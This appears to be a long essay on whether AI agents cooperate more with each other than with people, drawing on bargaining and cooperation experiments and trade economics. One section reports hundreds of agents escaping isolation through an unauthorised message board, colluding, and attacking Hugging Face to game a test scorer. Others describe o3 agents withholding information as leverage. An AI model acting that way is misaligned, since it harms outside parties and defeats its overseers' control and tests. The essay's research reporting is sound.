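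In each round, the group divided 12 points by moving around a grid on which each cell stood for one possible division. Players could not send messages. When two or three players stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal was final, and anyone left out got nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at first and lost its value steadily over two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

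In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned £0.879 per round on average and players labelled AI earned £0.725, about 18% less. The difference showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

Players labelled AI lost money partly because others left them out. They were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. They also got worse terms, earning £0.873 when they were included, compared with £0.996. To separate these effects, the researchers multiplied the difference in inclusion by the average payoff of an included player, and the difference in payoff by the average rate of inclusion:

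- Exclusion: 0.047 × £0.93 = £0.044, or 29% of the gap.
- Worse terms: £0.123 × 0.86 = £0.106, or 71% of the gap.

The total is £0.150 instead of £0.154 because this calculation gives every round equal weight.

Players labelled AI received worse terms from the first offer. When players labelled human faced one human and one AI opponent, they offered the human 3.33 points and the AI 2.39. Even in deals that all three players accepted, those labelled human earned about £0.117 more than those labelled AI. Guaranteeing AI representatives a place in every deal would therefore leave most of the disadvantage intact. By contrast, in earlier experiments with the same bargaining rules, women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out of deals.

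The label mattered most when a single AI faced two humans.

| Group | Average earnings of players labelled human | Average earnings of players labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | £0.805 | – |
| Two humans, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 |
| One human, two AIs | £0.873 | £0.756 |
| Three AIs | – | £0.768 |

Players labelled human earned more in mixed groups than in all-human groups, so they seem to have gained from the penalty on others. This is evidence against the idea that people will become outsiders, at least while they still take part in the bargaining.

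The researchers told half of the participants that the AIs were autonomous agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. If people had been less generous only because they thought nobody would benefit from the AI's earnings, the second description should have narrowed the gap. The gap was £0.160 with autonomous agents and £0.148 with delegates, which is not clearly smaller. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with the delegation description reducing the gap by up to £0.084, more than half, or increasing it by up to £0.069. An equivalence test narrowly failed to rule out a meaningful difference between the two descriptions, so a modest reduction remains possible.

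The experiment can't show whether people expected AIs to accept less, thought AIs deserved less, or both. It also measures only the effect of the label, and real agents may bargain better or worse than people. The participants were online workers in the United States who played for a bonus of at most about £3. They might behave differently with a supplier they hoped to deal with again.

### What the penalty costs an agent's owner

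If a similar penalty applies in real negotiations, the person who sends an agent will bear it. Suppose someone could gain 100 euros by negotiating in person, and her agent bargains as well as she does. With a penalty of 18%, the agent would bring back 82 euros, so sending it is worthwhile only if it saves her more than 18 euros' worth of time. If she placed no value on her time, the agent would have to bargain about 22% better than she does to make up for the penalty, since 82% of 122 is about 100.

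The freelance translator could also lose the job because of this penalty. Suppose she would accept 290 euros from the purchasing manager but holds out for 300 when the manufacturer's agent contacts her. With the 25 euros in dealing costs from the opening example, her offer comes to 325 euros instead of 315, while the agency's is still 301. By trying to get more out of a machine, she makes the agency's agent an even better choice. This happens only where people bargain, because if she published a fixed price, the manufacturer's agent would pay the same as everyone else.

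Owners could avoid the penalty by hiding that they use an agent. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who paired people with a human or a bot in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and sometimes misinformed them about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. Karpus and his co-authors warn that disguising agents could lead people to exploit humans more as well, because people would be unsure whether their partner is human.

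### What narrows the penalty

People cooperate much more with an AI if they can talk to it first. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people in British laboratories played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Participants cooperated 49% of the time if they couldn't talk to it, 84% if they could chat once before the game, and 85% if they could chat before every round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten with or without a chat, so chatting mostly changed people's behavior.

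With chat before every round, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. Their small preference for the AI was no longer statistically significant in the last three of the seven games. The comparison slightly favours the AI, because people had 120 seconds to chat with it, to allow for its slower replies, and only 40 seconds with another person. No two people played without chat, so the study can't show whether conversation removed a penalty against the AI or whether this game would have had none anyway. It does show that people don't always cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine.

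How much people cooperate with an AI agent also depends on the agent's character. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner in each round, after a short exchange of messages. The partner was either another person or one of three kinds of language-model agent. A cooperative agent tried to help its partner, a selfish one pursued only its own gain, and a fair one gave its own interest slightly more weight than the common interest. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as much as they did with each other.

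The cooperative agents always kept their promises, yet people cooperated with them significantly less than with other people. Participants who met these agents were split over whether others would reciprocate their cooperation or exploit it. The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, but participants still rated them as more trustworthy than humans. This fits the idea of algorithm exploitation, because people have less reason to expect easy gains from an agent that protects its own payoff.

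Wang and colleagues found that cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke promises. This doesn't show that breaking promises helps, because the three kinds of agent also wrote different messages, and the fair ones reached agreements to cooperate more often. In *Playing Against the Machine*, GPT-5.2 achieved high cooperation while rarely defecting first, though it retaliated for longer than people did. An agent may therefore be able to protect itself by responding firmly to cheating without cheating first.

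People may also find it harder to penalise a machine when they can't tell who did what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studied groups whose members saw only anonymous, combined results. Cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether it included an AI. Anonymity offers little protection to an agent negotiating a contract, because the other side knows whom it is dealing with.

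Giving an AI a gender has mixed effects. Bazazi and colleagues labelled partners as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. According to their 2024 preprint, people cooperated with female AIs 55.0% of the time and with male AIs 40.3%. They cooperated more with human women, at 62.2%. The female label made people more willing to trust an AI, but when they defected against it, they were especially likely to be exploiting it, having expected it to cooperate. Gender labels also carried prejudices about men and women over to machines.

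The penalty also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the original American experiments with 600 people in Japan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with people and AIs almost equally often, at 41% and 42%. In the Trust game, 66% of second players shared with a person and 56% with an AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the American experiment. The Japanese difference was not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could miss a small penalty.

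Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The result surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit AIs, though perhaps less. It suggests that the penalty depends partly on attitudes that can change. Both sets of data date from 2021 or earlier, before hundreds of millions of people began talking to chatbots, so attitudes in either country may have shifted since.

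### What an agent might learn from people

An agent that learned from this treatment could have a reason to prefer AI partners, though this is an inference from the experiments above, which did not test it. Suppose an AI is the first player in the Trust game. It gets 30 points if it stops. If it trusts the second player, it gets 70 points if that player shares and 0 otherwise. Trusting therefore earns more points on average than stopping if the second player shares more than 30/70 of the time, or about 43%.

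| Second player's partner | Share who returned trust | Average result of trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Person, United States | 75% | 52.5 points |
| AI, United States | 34% | 23.8 points |
| AI, Japan | 56% | 39.2 points |

An AI that learned from the American players would stop trusting people, while a human in its place would benefit from continuing to trust them. If other AIs shared more than 43% of the time, the payoffs alone would give it a reason to deal with them instead. In Japan, the same AI would learn to keep trusting people, though it might still prefer AIs if they returned its trust more often.

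In the bargaining experiment, players labelled AI earned £0.768 per round among other "AIs" and only £0.659 with two "humans", probably because nobody in an all-AI group could choose a human over them. The gap doesn't necessarily show that "AIs" favoured each other, because they were also people and they too made lower opening offers to opponents labelled AI. An agent that learned from these results might avoid competing with people for a deal, but would have no reason to avoid dealing with a person one to one.

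Instead of avoiding people, an agent could talk to them first, ask for a deposit or a contract, or let them move first. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people usually cooperated after the conversations. An agent that only dealt with people without talking to them might never learn this.

Karpus and his co-authors suggest that machines could learn to expect less cooperation from people and cooperate less themselves. People who now exploit AIs while expecting them to be kind would then have good reason to distrust them, and both sides could settle into mutual defection. That could happen only if agents carry lessons from one deal to the next, through memory or further training. GPT-5.2 could not do this in the experiment because the researchers erased its memory before each new game.

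## How well AI agents cooperate with each other in practice

Premise 4 is that AI agents cooperate with each other in practice. To show that they cooperate more readily with each other than with people, researchers would also need to observe them with human partners, because an agent that cooperates with everyone does not favor other AIs. Experiments on pairs and groups of AIs have found both near-perfect cooperation and surprising failures, but very few of these experiments included people.

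### The experiment the claim needs

To test whether the manufacturer's agent cooperates more with AIs than with people, researchers could have it play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either the agency's agent or the translator, and tell it either the truth or a lie about which one it is facing. The table shows invented results for how often the agent cooperates.

| | Agent believes its partner is an AI | Agent believes its partner is a person |
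|---|---|---|
| Partner is an AI | 80% | 75% |
| Partner is a person | 60% | 55% |

Changing only the agent's belief about whether its partner is an AI or a human shifts its cooperation rate by 5 percentage points, while changing only the actual partner shifts it by 20. This agent has little bias and mostly reacts to what its partner does, so it would treat a person who played like an AI almost as well as it treats an AI. If belief accounted for the 20 points instead, people would benefit much less from playing like an AI.

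The researchers would also have to tell all the human partners the same thing about the agent, since some people cooperate less with a partner they think is a machine. And they would need AI partners that run on different models from the agent's, or they might mistake the agent's preference for copies of itself for a preference for AIs in general.

The 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues varied both what the partner was and what players believed it was, but the players were people. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played against partners introduced as a human, a rule-based AI or a language model, and this description alone affected most measures of cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* compared human and AI partners using the same software and rules, but the 234 participants weren't misled about their partner, so the study can't separate the effect of the partner's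 behaviour from the effect of participants' beliefs about it.

Fewer studies have observed how the AI behaves. When Wang, Gu and colleagues told agents that the other group was human, the agents stopped favouring their own group. But those agents were only dividing points between others and had nothing to gain by cheating. None of the experiments in this section put an AI agent through all four conditions.

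### Pairs of people and machines

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues compared human pairs, machine pairs and mixed pairs, years before language-model agents existed. They first tested 25 algorithms against each other in repeated two-player games. S++ performed best overall. It calculates a set of strategies from the rules of the game. Some of these strategies aim for a particular split of the gains and punish a partner who departs from it, while others follow a plan without punishing.

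S++ also has an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. It considers only strategies that could earn at least that much, follows one of them for several rounds, and then moves the level towards what it actually earned. Suppose the level starts at 4 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which S++ can earn only by exploiting its partner some of the time. The partner resists, so S++ earns 1 point a round. If the level moves a fifth of the way towards its earnings each time, it falls to 3.4 and then to 2.92. S++ will then consider strategies that lead to mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points a round.

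In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way, S++ tried to bully a copy of itself, failed, and switched to fair strategies. But it learned to give in to a program that always bullied. It also bullied a weaker learning algorithm for as long as this benefited it, so it did not give partners special treatment for being machines.

S++ reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people didn't cooperate consistently with each other either. The researchers therefore added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages with no direct effect on payoffs. The new version, S#, picks messages from a fixed list to match its current strategy and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

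In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, on screens that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. The rate of mutual cooperation doubled when partners could send messages, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages. When all pairs could send messages, the two copies of S# cooperated far more consistently than the other pairs.

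Crandall and his co-authors attribute the machines' advantage to S# rarely breaking off cooperation once it was established and usually doing what it had announced. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which almost always cost them money, and a sizeable share broke promises. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# if people had kept cooperating and kept their promises as reliably as the algorithm did.

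This is the best experimental support for the claim, because the same algorithm cooperated more with a machine than with people, and hiding the players' identities rules out human bias as the cause. But the machine was always a copy of the algorithm, and S++'s treatment of weaker algorithms suggests that an unfamiliar machine might have fared worse. A reliable person could also match the behaviour that produced the advantage. A follow-up, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that without messages S# cooperates substantially more with like-minded machines than with people. Today's agents are less likely to have this problem because they can talk to people in ordinary language.

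### Language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Language models usually cooperate with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma unless their instructions make them competitive. For *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used the payoffs from the opening section but called the two choices L and R, so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. After a round of mutual cooperation, all five kept cooperating.

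The models then played ten rounds against each other and against themselves. When they were told only that the game would last at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated throughout. When they were told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. The other four cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round would have earned them more.

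Adding one sentence could end this cooperation. When Pal and his co-authors told the models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected. All five models did so when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible. Telling a purchasing agent to get the lowest price it can is a similar instruction.

The models also differed in how they responded to incentives. Cooperation is riskier if the game may end soon, because there is less time to punish cheating. GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less in some situations as the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 1% to 50%, while Claude's strategy stayed the same.

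The prompts described the partner only as "another agent", so these results can't show whether the models would have cooperated less with a person. Comparing models with human players doesn't help much either. According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. The open-source models didn't reproduce this drop, and several cooperated more than people did. But a model that cooperates regardless of circumstances may well cooperate with people too. By contrast, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which tested only ten people, found that they kept up more long-term cooperation than the best model after a partner changed strategy.

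How much newer models cooperate depends heavily on how their partner plays. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones, who try to take the larger share. A partner's reputation mattered less, with scores of 61.9 for a good one and 41.5 for a bad one, and the partner's emotions made no clear difference. If models respond to people the same way, they should cooperate readily with someone who acts generously, but a friendly manner may make little difference.

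### Help that costs nothing

Agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they have no reason to cheat. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a simulated company in which ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the hundred pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them, and submit finished tasks without limit or penalty.

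An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. Each agent earned $10,000 for every task it submitted and nothing for helping, so a purely selfish agent would be indifferent about sharing. But all of the agents had instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue, so an obedient agent would always share.

The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit tasks as soon as they are complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, while OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, compared with 50% for the smaller o3-mini. Across the eight models, general ability hardly predicted the result.

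A low score could mean that agents won't help or that they are bad at the job. To distinguish these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested all the missing information for the agents, so they mainly had to decide whether to send what others needed. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to request the right information and submit their tasks. The researchers also searched the agents' private notes for talk of withholding information or using it as leverage.

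| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Notes about withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
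| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

When replies were automatic, o3 did almost perfectly, so it understood the job, but it still did badly when requests were automatic instead. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were unwilling to share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but was poor at asking and submitting.

There is strong evidence that o3 agents withheld information to bargain with, because their notes also suggest this. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, though nothing in the instructions mentioned trade. If ten agents all wait for the others to share information first, they will get little done.

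The evidence that o3-mini refuses to share is weaker. When its agents made their own requests, they answered about 95% of them and almost never wrote about withholding. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests automatically, which should have made the task easier. In that setup, its agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks they could have completed, which has nothing to do with refusing to share. Perhaps the large number of requests confused them.

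The researchers then tried two simple remedies: spelling out the best policy in the instructions, and paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task.

| Model | Tasks normally | With explicit policy | With bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |

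Yadav and colleagues take this to mean that instructions help agents that lack skill and payment helps agents that are unwilling. That fits o3, which nearly tripled its output with the bonus. GPT-5-mini fits less well, because they had classed it as unwilling but it gained more from the instructions. However, the instructions also told agents to send information to anyone who asked, so they may have increased willingness as well as skill.

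Hiding the other agents' earnings raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from 12 tasks to 25, perhaps because it made the agents less competitive, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

All ten agents in each group were copies of each other, so this experiment is evidence against the idea that copies cooperate automatically. It included no human partners, and o3 might have withheld information from a human colleague in the same way. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of which current models share information.

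### Playing against oneself

Telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself can change how much it cooperates, but not in a consistent direction. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally.

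Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. If both contribute everything, they get 16 each, and if neither contributes, they keep 10 each. If only one contributes everything, that player gets 8 and the free rider gets 18. The choice between contributing everything and nothing is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own points. In a second study, they reworded the instructions and stopped asking the models to explain their choices or reminding them of their opponent in every round. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it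 was told it was playing itself rather than another AI agent.

| Model | Both collective, first study | Both selfish, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish models contributed more to a supposed copy of themselves, as one would expect if they reasoned that a copy would choose as they do. But models that care about collective welfare contributed less, which the same reasoning doesn't explain. In the second study, most of the differences shrank to half a point or less and some changed direction, so the effect depends heavily on the wording and set-up. The reminders may also have affected the results, since Claude Sonnet 4's responses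 sometimes seemed irritated by them and one complained of "the SEVENTH reminder".

In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was told the others were copies, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

Long and Teplica never told a model that its partner was human, though they suggest doing so as a next step. Their results compare how models treat themselves with how they treat other AIs, and therefore don't show whether models treat AIs differently from people.

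Similarity between models may affect how well they cooperate even when nobody tells them about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that models cooperated more when their internal representations were alike, across four games that included a public goods game. Some of the other games, such as guessing words together, are closer to coordination than cooperation, and two similar models may succeed at them because they think of the same answers. If cooperation depends on similarity, agents that run on very different models may have less of an advantage over people when working with other agents.

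### Do better reasoners free-ride?

In a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, summarised by Long and Teplica, seven language models played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, often defected, while models without this step largely cooperated. Contributing nothing is the best choice for a selfish player in any single round, so a model that analyses the game carefully may be more likely to find that strategy.

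Later evidence suggests that agents do not generally cooperate less with each other as they become more capable. GPT-5 cooperated until the last round in the games that Pal and colleagues ran, and the newer reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* cooperated with generous partners nearly all the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, shared information better than any other model in the simulated company.

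These games had two players, and free riding is harder to deter in public goods games with larger groups. An agent with one partner can punish defection by defecting in return, but in a group of four, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the two members who did nothing wrong. The finding may therefore still hold for groups of current models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different developers and generations have become more alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. A developer's training choices seem to affect cooperation more than reasoning ability alone does.

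### Agents that acted together without permission

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and attacked another company together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined these agents' messages and reasoning for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. Some tests were impossible to pass in the intended way, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

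One agent started an unauthorised message board to ask for help, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. Eventually, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hoping to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The agents quickly organised themselves without being given a protocol or needing to read each other's code. Some became coordinators who assigned work to others, and a few recruited volunteers for risky experiments. They invented personal mailboxes, signals for stopping or vetoing an action, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that a single agent could not have, even with much more time.

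The agents were much less successful at their main aim. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers and reject them. OpenAI ran no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. Agents with the same training may share mistaken assumptions, in which case adding more agents does little to correct an error.

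Most of the agents seem to have joined the attack because they expected to benefit. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in their private reasoning, and an agent could have more than one. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or return a favour. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the agents valued each other mainly for their usefulness, and might have worked just as eagerly with a useful human.

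Some agents did take risks for the group. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own test, and one gave in after others urged it to "honor" its commitment. Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had little time left or believed they had already failed. Another agent cancelled its experiment minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own result too high for such a small benefit. One refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026).

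About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood each other's terse messages without explanation, which Wijk and colleagues think may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. Their cooperation may therefore reflect that training rather than a general tendency of AIs to side with each other.

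The agents also shared a goal. A trick that fooled the scorer would help every agent, and one agent's success took nothing from another's. Sharing information therefore mostly required coordination, and only the risky experiments involved a real sacrifice. Buyers and sellers have much less of a shared interest, because every euro the buyer saves is one the seller loses.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read over a thousand very long records, and they warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. No people took part in the message board, so the incident can't show whether the agents would have cooperated less with humans. The incident does show that AI agents can collude on a large scale. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most of those active at the time joined it.

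### What cooperation depends on

The choice of model made the largest difference in the experiments. In the simulated company, ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro finished nearly five times as many tasks as ten copies of o3, with the same instructions and rewards. Predictions about AI agents in general are therefore likely to be wrong about many of them. The difference between models also suggests that developers can, to some extent, train agents to share information or refuse to collude.

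Incentives and instructions could outweigh the differences between models. A small bonus raised o3 from second-to-last place to about the level of o3-mini without one, and adding one competitive sentence to the instructions made cooperative models defect. This matters for trade between agents with different owners, because most owners will want their agent to put their interests first. Such agents can still complete a sale that benefits both sides, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's office market, but they may cheat when they expect to get away with it.

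Agents also need a way to communicate. The July incident could not have grown as it did without the message board, and people and S# cooperated twice as often when they could exchange messages. But being able to communicate doesn't guarantee good teamwork. Yadav and colleagues doubled the group from 10 agents to 20, which would have doubled the output with perfect play. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output rose by 82%, and DeepSeek-R1's did not rise at all, perhaps because each agent had more messages and partners to keep track of.

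It is therefore plausible that agents can usually complete deals that suit both owners, which is all the weak version of the argument needs from Premise 4. The strong version needs AIs with different makers and conflicting goals to cooperate even when each could gain a lot by cheating. The July agents came from one company and shared a goal, so they are poor evidence for that. Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs that included people, but Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much if people had kept their promises and continued cooperating once it was working.

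## When cheaper dealing among AI agents leaves people out

Premise 5 is that people are left out if AI agents can complete ordinary deals with each other at a lower cost than with people. Whether this happens depends largely on what it costs people to do the work. Someone who works cheaply can get back into the market by hiring an agent, but an agent can't help someone whose work costs far more than a machine's. Other people, such as the customers of sellers whose software keeps prices high, lose from arrangements they never tried to join.

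### The cheaper producer loses the job

A buyer values a service at 100. A human seller can produce it for 70, and dealing with her costs another 15, so the sale creates a surplus of 15 for her and the buyer to share. An AI seller can produce the same service for 80. If dealing with the AI also costs 15, the surplus is only 5, and the human gets the job. If dealing with the AI costs 1, the surplus is 19. The AI's owner can then offer the buyer a better deal, so the human loses the job even though she can produce the service for 10 less.

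| | Surplus with the human | Surplus with the AI | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing costs 15 with either seller | 15 | 5 | Human |
| Dealing with the AI costs 1 | 15 | 19 | AI |
| The human also hires an agent | 26 | 19 | Human |
| She hires an agent, but needs 98 to produce the service | −2 | 19 | AI |

If the winner always charges as much as possible without losing the buyer, the human at first charges almost 80, making a profit of 10 and leaving the buyer 5. Once dealing with the AI costs 1, its owner charges almost 84, making a profit of 4 and leaving the buyer 15. The human loses 10, while the buyer and the AI's owner together gain 14.

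The economist Jacob Viner described a similar effect in *The Customs Union Issue* (1950), a book about countries that abolish tariffs among themselves but keep them against everyone else. A member country may stop importing from the cheapest producer, which is outside the union, and buy from a more expensive member because only the outsider's goods still carry a tariff. Viner called this trade diversion. In the example, the buyer's agent and the AI seller are like members of the union, and the extra cost of dealing with the human works like the tariff.

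Unlike a tariff, which transfers money to the government, the time a buyer's agent spends waiting for a person to reply benefits no one. A country wastes resources if it buys from a costlier producer just to avoid a tariff. But when the buyer switches to the AI, the total cost of production and dealing falls from 85 to 81, so the switch is efficient even though the human bears the loss.

It would be trade diversion in Viner's full sense if the human's dealing cost were artificial. Suppose dealing with her really cost only 1, but a platform charged human sellers an access fee of 14. The buyer would still choose the AI, and the economy would use 81 to get a service it could have had for 71. A regulator has good reason to forbid such a fee, but much less reason to stop agents from dealing quickly.

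### What an agent can fix

The human could hire a selling agent for a fee of 3 and bring the cost of dealing with her down to 1. Her surplus would then be 100 − 70 − 3 − 1 = 26, and she would win the job back. With the AI still competing, she could charge almost 80 and keep 7 after paying the fee. That is less than the 10 she made originally, because she now has to pay an agent to win the job she used to win without one.

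A weak agent could cost her more than its fee by bargaining badly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they also did so in Anthropic's office market. If her agent gave away more than 7, she would be working at a loss.

If she needs 98 to produce the service, no agent can help. Her surplus with the agent is −2, and even if dealing with her cost nothing, it would be 2, far below the AI's 19. Representation can therefore make up for high dealing costs but not for low productivity.

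The same limit applies if the AI gets cheaper. A human who has an agent and produces for 70 keeps the job as long as the AI's production cost stays above 73. If developers cut that cost by a tenth, from 80 to 72, she loses the job again, and this time faster communication can't get it back. In the long run, premise 5 depends on whether people still have anything to sell that AIs can't supply more cheaply.

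### Comparative advantage

Many economists would expect people to keep trading with AIs even if AIs did everything better. Their reason is comparative advantage, the idea that each producer should specialise in whatever it gives up least to make. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this to a radiologist. An AI could take over the parts of her job that require a lot of context, but the same computing power could diagnose thousands of other scans instead.

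For example, suppose an AI can read 1,000 scans or handle 10 difficult consultations with an hour of computing, while a radiologist can read 10 scans or handle 2 consultations in an hour. The AI is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to handle one consultation, it could read 100 scans, while the radiologist could read only 5 in the time she takes. If the AI's owner pays her the value of 50 scans for each consultation, both sides do better than they would alone.

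This works only while computing is scarce. If the owner can rent another hour of computing for $2, and that hour covers ten consultations, the radiologist can't charge more than 20 cents for each one. She would still have work, but she would earn at most 40 cents an hour. As Econlib acknowledges, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* raises the problem of how people who own no capital would live on such wages.

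Cheap computing also makes dealing costs matter more. A dealing cost of 50 cents is trivial when a consultation is worth $50, but it rules out the trade when the consultation is worth 20 cents. People could therefore drop out of the market well before their work becomes worthless, and small delays that buyers now tolerate could be enough to prevent a trade.

The theory also assumes that each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the stronger side can gain from trade and still gain more by taking the other's property. Colonial history has many examples. People can rely on comparative advantage only as long as something protects what they own.

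*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which trade with powerful AIs can stop without anyone using force. Each agent chooses what share of its money to spend with others and keeps to that share forever. Money that a person spends with an AI comes back to her only if the AI buys something from her. If it buys nothing, she eventually runs out of money, so she does better to ignore the AI, however good its services are. Even if it spends all its money with her, she gains from buying its services only if each dollar buys her more than twice what she could produce for herself.

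The result depends on fixed prices. In a real market, if AIs bought little from people, people's prices would fall until somebody bought from them, and comparative advantage relies on this adjustment. The people in the model can also keep trading with each other. They miss the benefits of AI but keep those of the old economy, as long as they still own the land, energy and machines they need.

### Why people don't trade with ants

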